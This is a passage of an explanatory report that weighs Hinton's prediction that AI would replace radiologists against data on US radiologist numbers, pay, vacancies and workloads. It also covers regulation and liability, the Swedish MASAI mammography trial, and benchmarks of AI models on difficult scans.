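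The defence concedes that Hinton's training advice was wrong, but Mayo's growth alone doesn't show this. West points out that the supply of radiologists is artificially limited, so a fall in demand might lower their pay without changing how many have jobs. Mayo can also recruit from other hospitals, so its growth is weak evidence that the country wanted more radiologists, though it is good evidence that Mayo did. Pay and unfilled posts across the United States are a better test of the advice.

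Huang says the researchers who predicted superhuman computer vision "were absolutely right", and his date of 2019 or 2020 falls within Hinton's five years. Some evidence from that period supports the narrow claim about performance. According to Mousa's essay, CheXNet, a model released in 2017 and trained on more than 100,000 chest X-rays, detected pneumonia more accurately than a panel of radiologists. But pneumonia is one finding on one kind of image, and Mousa reports that such tools often do worse in hospitals than in benchmark tests.

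## Radiologist numbers across the United States and tests of AI on scans

The United States has more radiologists than it did in 2016, and employers still have trouble filling posts despite paying much more. This is stronger evidence against Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists than Mayo's hiring is. Tests of his claim that AI would outperform radiologists have given mixed results. AI reads screening mammograms about as well as radiologists do, but general-purpose models have done much worse than radiologists on hard cases.

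### National headcount

Herpfer told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the number of active US radiologists has grown by about 10 percent in ten years. The article gives no source for this, but a published count agrees with it. Ajay Malhotra of Yale and colleagues counted 38,306 practising radiologists in 2022, according to Radiology Business' *Radiologist pipeline barely keeping pace with population growth*. That was about 12 percent more than in 2010, or just under 10 percent per decade. Most of the increase matched population growth, as the number of radiologists per 100,000 people rose only from 11.1 to 11.5.

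A second count, by the Harvey L. Neiman Health Policy Institute of the American College of Radiology (ACR), shows faster growth. It covers radiologists enrolled to treat patients on Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people over 65. Their number rose 17.3 percent, from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023 (Imaging Technology News, 2024).

The forecast of 26 percent growth, which Stempniak attributed to the Times, comes from Christensen, Parikh and colleagues (2025), in *Projected US Radiologist Supply, 2025 to 2055*. They started with 37,482 radiologists in 2023, added the people they expected to enter the profession and subtracted those they expected to leave. This gave 47,119 in 2055, an increase of 25.7 percent. The increase is 40.3 percent if residency places keep growing and, according to the ACR, 20.9 percent if radiologists keep leaving at the higher rates seen since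 the pandemic. All of these are forecasts of the supply of radiologists, not the demand for them, so they are not evidence about AI.

| Source | Who it covers | Period | Growth | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiology Business | Practising US radiologists | 2010–2022 | 12% | 0.9% |
| Imaging Technology News | Medicare-enrolled radiologists | 2014–2023 | 17.3% | 1.8% |
| Christensen and colleagues | Projected US radiologists | 2023–2055 | 25.7% | 0.7% |
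| Lohr | Mayo Clinic's radiologists | 2016–2025 | 55% | About 5% |

### Training places, pay and vacancies

Hospitals did the opposite of what Hinton advised. Malhotra's group found that the number of radiology residency places rose by 33 percent between 2010 and 2025, to 1,449. (Mousa gives 1,208 for diagnostic radiology programmes in 2025, which was also a record.)

If hospitals had followed Hinton's advice and stopped training radiologists in 2016, no new ones would have started work from 2022 to 2026. Even at the 2010 level of about 1,090 training places a year, there would have been about 5,400 fewer radiologists by a rough calculation, equal to 14 percent of the 2022 workforce. The share of radiologists who stop practising each year also rose from 1.1 percent in 2014 to 2.5 percent in 2022, according to the ACR.

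Pay has also risen. Mousa's Works in Progress article puts the average income at $520,000 in 2025, 48 percent more than in 2015. Quiroz-Gutierrez cites an apparently more recent Medscape figure of $571,000, up 9 percent in a year. Consumer prices rose by roughly a third over the decade, so by Mousa's figure radiologists' real pay grew by only about a tenth. Still, there is no sign of the fall in pay that West thought weaker demand might cause.

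The recruiting platform RadBoard.io found 7,469 active job postings for radiologists in May 2026, equal to almost a fifth of the workforce, but many of these must come from radiologists changing employers. *Radiologist turnover has doubled since 2013* (Stephens, 2026) reports that 8.5 percent a year were changing employers by 2022, up from 5.3 percent, which is a rise of 61 percent rather than the doubling in the title. That is more than 3,000 moves a year, and each leaves a post to fill even if there is no national shortage. The 1,470 postings that had been open for more than 60 days, equal to about 4 percent of the workforce, are better evidence of a shortage.

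Patients are also waiting longer for results. The time taken to report a Medicare patient's scan rose by 113 percent between 2014 and 2023, according to AuntMinnie's *Imaging turnaround times continued to climb in 2024*. Most of the increase came between 2021 and 2023, when a halt in training would have begun to reduce the supply of radiologists.

Still, the country is short of doctors in general, not just radiologists. The federal Health Resources and Services Administration expects it to have 90 percent of the radiologists it needs in 2038, compared with 88 percent of the physicians it needs overall. Hinton was wrong to think there were plenty of radiologists, but the shortage isn't evidence that AI has made them more valuable than other doctors.

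### Why Mayo grew faster than the profession

If the whole profession had grown by 55 percent since 2016, the country would have had about 49,000 radiologists in 2025, more than Christensen and colleagues expect in 2055 if the number of residency places stays the same. Mayo could grow that fast because it is one employer, and large employers have been employing a growing share of the workforce.

Between 2014 and 2023, the number of practices with radiologists fell by 14.7 percent, from 5,059 to 4,313. The ACR reports that the average practice grew from 45 to 89 physicians across all specialties. The average number of radiologists per practice rose from 9.7 to 17.9, but this probably counts some radiologists more than once, presumably because many belong to more than one practice. Dividing the total number of radiologists by the number of practices gives only 6.1 in 2014 and 8.4 in 2023.

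According to Diagnostic Imaging, the number of practices with 100 or more radiologists rose by 115, or 348.5 percent, which means it went from 33 to 148.

Suppose a region has 1,000 radiologists, 100 at a large hospital and 900 in smaller practices. Ten years later the region has 1,100, in line with Herpfer's 10 percent, and the hospital has 155. The hospital has grown by 55 percent, and the smaller practices, which now have 945, have grown by 5 percent. If the region had instead gained no radiologists and the hospital had bought practices with 55, it could still truthfully report growth of 55 percent, but the smaller practices would be down to 845.

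### What keeps demand high

Radiologists as a group have far more scans to read than they did in 2018, but the average radiologist reads about the same number per day. Quiroz-Gutierrez writes that case loads "skyrocketed 25%" between 2018 and early 2025, which could be misread as an increase in each radiologist's work. The figure apparently comes from a study by Matthew Davenport, a radiologist at Michigan Medicine, and colleagues, who analysed more than 46 million examinations at about 170 sites in 19 states. According to Radiology Business' *Imaging volumes continue rising, but not all radiologists shouldering the same burden*, the total rose by roughly 31 percent, while the average per radiologist went from 49.1 examinations a day to 49.4. The number of radiologists working at the sites rose by nearly 24 percent.

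Changes in workload varied widely around the average. The busiest quarter of radiologists went from 56.6 examinations a day to 73.9 and also worked more days, while the bottom quarter dropped from nearly 79 to 54. Radiologists who complain that their own workloads have risen may well be right.

The flat average number of scans per radiologist also suggests that AI has not saved radiologists much reading time, although any time saved might have gone to more complicated scans or other work. Curtis Langlotz, who directs Stanford's centre for AI in medical imaging, offers another explanation in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (2026). He says programs that flag possible findings can slow radiologists down, because somebody has to work out which findings are real.

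An ageing population adds to demand, but less than population growth does. In *Projected US Imaging Utilization, 2025 to 2055*, Christensen, Drake and colleagues (2025) project that if use per person stays at current levels, Americans will have 17 to 27 percent more scans in 2055 than in 2023, depending on the type of scan. Population growth accounts for 73 to 88 percent of the increase and ageing for the rest. Demand is much harder to forecast than supply, since the projections range from 5.6 percent fewer scans to 45.2 percent more if recent trends in use per person continue until 2030.

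Faster reading can itself lead to more scans. Mousa gives the example of hospitals replacing film with digital images in the early 2000s. Within a year, radiologists at Vancouver General Hospital became 27 percent more productive on plain X-rays and 98 percent more productive on CT. Departments that made the switch cut X-ray reporting times by half or more. No radiologists lost their jobs, and scans per 1,000 insured Americans rose by 60 percent between 2000 and 2008. This supports Hinton's later argument about elastic demand, although he attributed the increase in demand to lower prices rather than shorter waits. However, a radiologist who commented on the Works in Progress article said that CT and MRI growth had begun well before hospitals went digital, so faster reading can't explain all of it.

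### Payment, liability and approval

Medicare and Medicaid (the public programme for people on low incomes) pay for reading a scan only if a licensed physician does the final read. A hospital that let software report scans alone would lose that income, however accurate the software was.

It might also lose its insurance. Mousa quotes a standard malpractice clause under which "no indemnity is afforded for diagnoses generated autonomously by software", and the insurer Berkley has an "Absolute AI Exclusion". Diagnostic errors already account for about a third of malpractice payouts. Insurers worry that one faulty program could harm many more patients than one careless doctor before anyone noticed.

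The FDA also makes it easier to sell software that a doctor supervises. The maker of an assistive tool only has to show that it performs as well as products already on the market. The maker of an autonomous tool must also prove that it will reject any image it can't reliably interpret, such as a blurred one. The eye-screening program IDx-DR is limited to adults who haven't already been diagnosed with the disease it screens for, and it accepts only photographs above a set resolution.

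Regulators have reason to be cautious because earlier software for reading mammograms did well in trials but not in clinics. The FDA approved the software, which marked suspicious areas, in 1998, and from 2001 Medicare paid radiologists $7 extra for using it. By 2010 clinics were using it on about 74 percent of American mammograms. But researchers who examined 430,000 mammograms from 43 clinics found that the seven clinics that adopted the software did 20 percent more biopsies and found no more cancer. In a 2004 experiment, specialists who used the software's marks caught barely half of the cancers, while others who read the same films without them caught 68 percent. Many seemed to assume that a film without marks was clean. Medicare stopped the extra payment in 2018.

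These rules protect radiologists from replacement, but they can't fully explain the demand for radiologists. A doctor who must sign every report could still sign many more with good software, but the number of examinations per radiologist had hardly changed by early 2025.

### AI in breast screening

The strongest trial of AI in reading scans is Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI), which Lund University ran in Sweden. The researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram, as is usual in Sweden. In the other group, a commercial program called Transpara first gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*. The program also marked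 suspicious areas for the radiologists.

Radiologists using AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and had 44 percent less reading to do, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*. Finding more cancers is not necessarily better, because some would never have caused harm. So the researchers followed the women for two years and counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal mammogram and before the next one is due. The final results, published in The Lancet in January 2026, showed 12 percent fewer interval cancers in the AI group (82) than in the control group (93), according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

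That difference could be due to chance. The trial was designed to show that AI-supported reading was no worse than reading by two radiologists, which it did, but it was too small to prove that AI support was better on this measure. Screening did catch 80.5 percent of cancers with AI support, compared with 73.8 percent without it, and false alarms did not increase. Hall (2026), in *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact*, lists as the main limitations that the trial covered only one AI program, one make of mammography equipment and one round of screening.

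MASAI compared a radiologist using AI with two radiologists working without it. The AI group needed 44 percent fewer readings, or about 1.1 per woman instead of two, so nearly all of the saving came from dropping the second reader. At least one radiologist still read every mammogram. American clinics normally have only one reader, so they could not save 44 percent of the reading, though they might well find more cancers with AI.

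The evidence for software working alone is good, but the results depend on how researchers test the radiologists. The European Society of Breast Imaging's recommendations, *ESR Essentials*, describe a program that outperformed 61 percent of 101 radiologists across nine sets of mammograms. They also cite a review of 16 studies that measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a reader rates a randomly chosen scan with cancer as more suspicious than one without. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect. In experiments where radiologists read a prepared set of ordinary mammograms, AI scored 0.87 and the radiologists 0.81. When the reviewers instead used the radiologists' readings of the same scans in real screening programmes, the two were about equal.

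The second comparison deserves more weight. Mousa cites a study of 27 mammogram readers whose accuracy on a test set had almost no correlation with their accuracy on patients. On the narrow reading of Hinton's performance claim, then, AI now matches radiologists at screening mammograms and may be slightly better.

### General-purpose models on hard cases

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini are a natural test of the broad reading of Hinton's claim because they will answer questions about any image. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) tested five of them on 50 difficult X-rays, CT scans and MRI scans, asking for the single most specific diagnosis. Four experienced radiologists and four trainees answered the same cases. An exact answer earned one point, and a partly correct answer earned half a point. The radiologists scored 83 percent and the trainees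 45 percent. Among the models, GPT-5 scored highest, at 30 percent, and Claude Opus 4.1 scored lowest, at 1 percent.

Two radiologists picked the cases because they were hard, and each case had one clear answer that a reader could get from the image. The test is therefore weak evidence about the routine scans that fill most of a radiologist's day, where the gap could be much smaller.

The models improved quickly. In November 2025, three months after the original tests, the same group reported in *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* that the new model had scored 51 percent. The claim that it beat the trainees is doubtful, because the original paper gives them an overall score of 45 percent but scores of 57 percent on CT, 58 percent on MRI and 53 percent on X-rays, which cannot average 45. If the breakdown is right, the trainees scored about 56 percent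 and were still ahead. Either way, the model was more than 30 points behind the experienced radiologists.

The group's 2026 version tests 16 models on 200 cases and also scores the models' confidence and whether they indicate when they can't determine an answer. According to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, many of the models gave wrong findings with full confidence.

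*ABRA* (May 2026) is a benchmark that tests finding an abnormality separately from the rest of the work. It had ten models operate the software that radiologists use to view scans. Most models marked the findings in the viewer almost perfectly when the benchmark supplied them. When the models had to find the abnormalities themselves, the best one succeeded 25 percent of the time and GPT-5.4 succeeded 3 percent of the time.

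In November 2026, researchers tested newer models, including Gemini 4, in a different way. They asked the models about an abnormality in medical images before and after digitally erasing it. *Measuring and Attributing Evidence Sensitivity in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that the nine leading models answered 83 to 89 percent of the answerable questions correctly, but still reported the abnormality in 41 to 62 percent of the images after it was erased. Some of the images were colonoscopy pictures rather than scans, but the weakness would be serious in radiology, where most screening examinations are normal. A small model built for medical images made this mistake far less often.

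Specialised models may generally perform better than general-purpose ones. The Australian company Harrison.ai built a set of mock cases in the style of the British radiology fellowship exam. It reports in *Domain beats generalist where it counts* that its own model scored 86.5 and GPT-5.4 scored 44, against a pass mark of 73.2. The company wrote the test and sells the technology, so an outside group should repeat the comparison before anyone relies on it.

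### Scans that no radiologist reads

Some hospital leaders think AI is ready to work alone. Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospital system, has said that if the rules allowed it, "we could replace a great deal of radiologists with AI at this moment." AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn't remove risk* quotes Katz and argues that AI isn't ready to replace radiologists at any meaningful scale. The mammography results support Katz's view for that one kind of scan, but the tests on hard cases favor AuntMinnie's.

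Here & Now's *How AI is reshaping radiology* (2026) reports that new "AI-native" practices claim to make radiologists more efficient and, in some cases, to diagnose patients better. Aidoc is testing First Read, which drafts a complete report for the radiologist to review. Imaging Technology News' *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI* (2026) describes a study of more than 20,000 CT and chest X-ray cases, in which specialists judged radiologists' reports without knowing which were written with the software. The study tested radiologists working with AI, as Hinton now predicts they will, rather than AI working alone.

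Europe has gone further. In September 2026, a month before Hinton's ten-year limit, the German company Vara received certification for software that can report normal breast screening examinations in 32 European countries without a radiologist looking at them (Blake, 2026, *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports*). The certification allows clinics to use the software this way but does not require them to.

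A Norwegian study suggests how much work such software could take over. Researchers applied a different program to 30,724 past screening examinations and calculated what would have happened if radiologists had read only the ones it rated as high risk. This could have cut human reading by about 70 percent while missing 2.7 percent of the cancers that screening had found, according to Michael Yao and Chae (2026) in *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening*.
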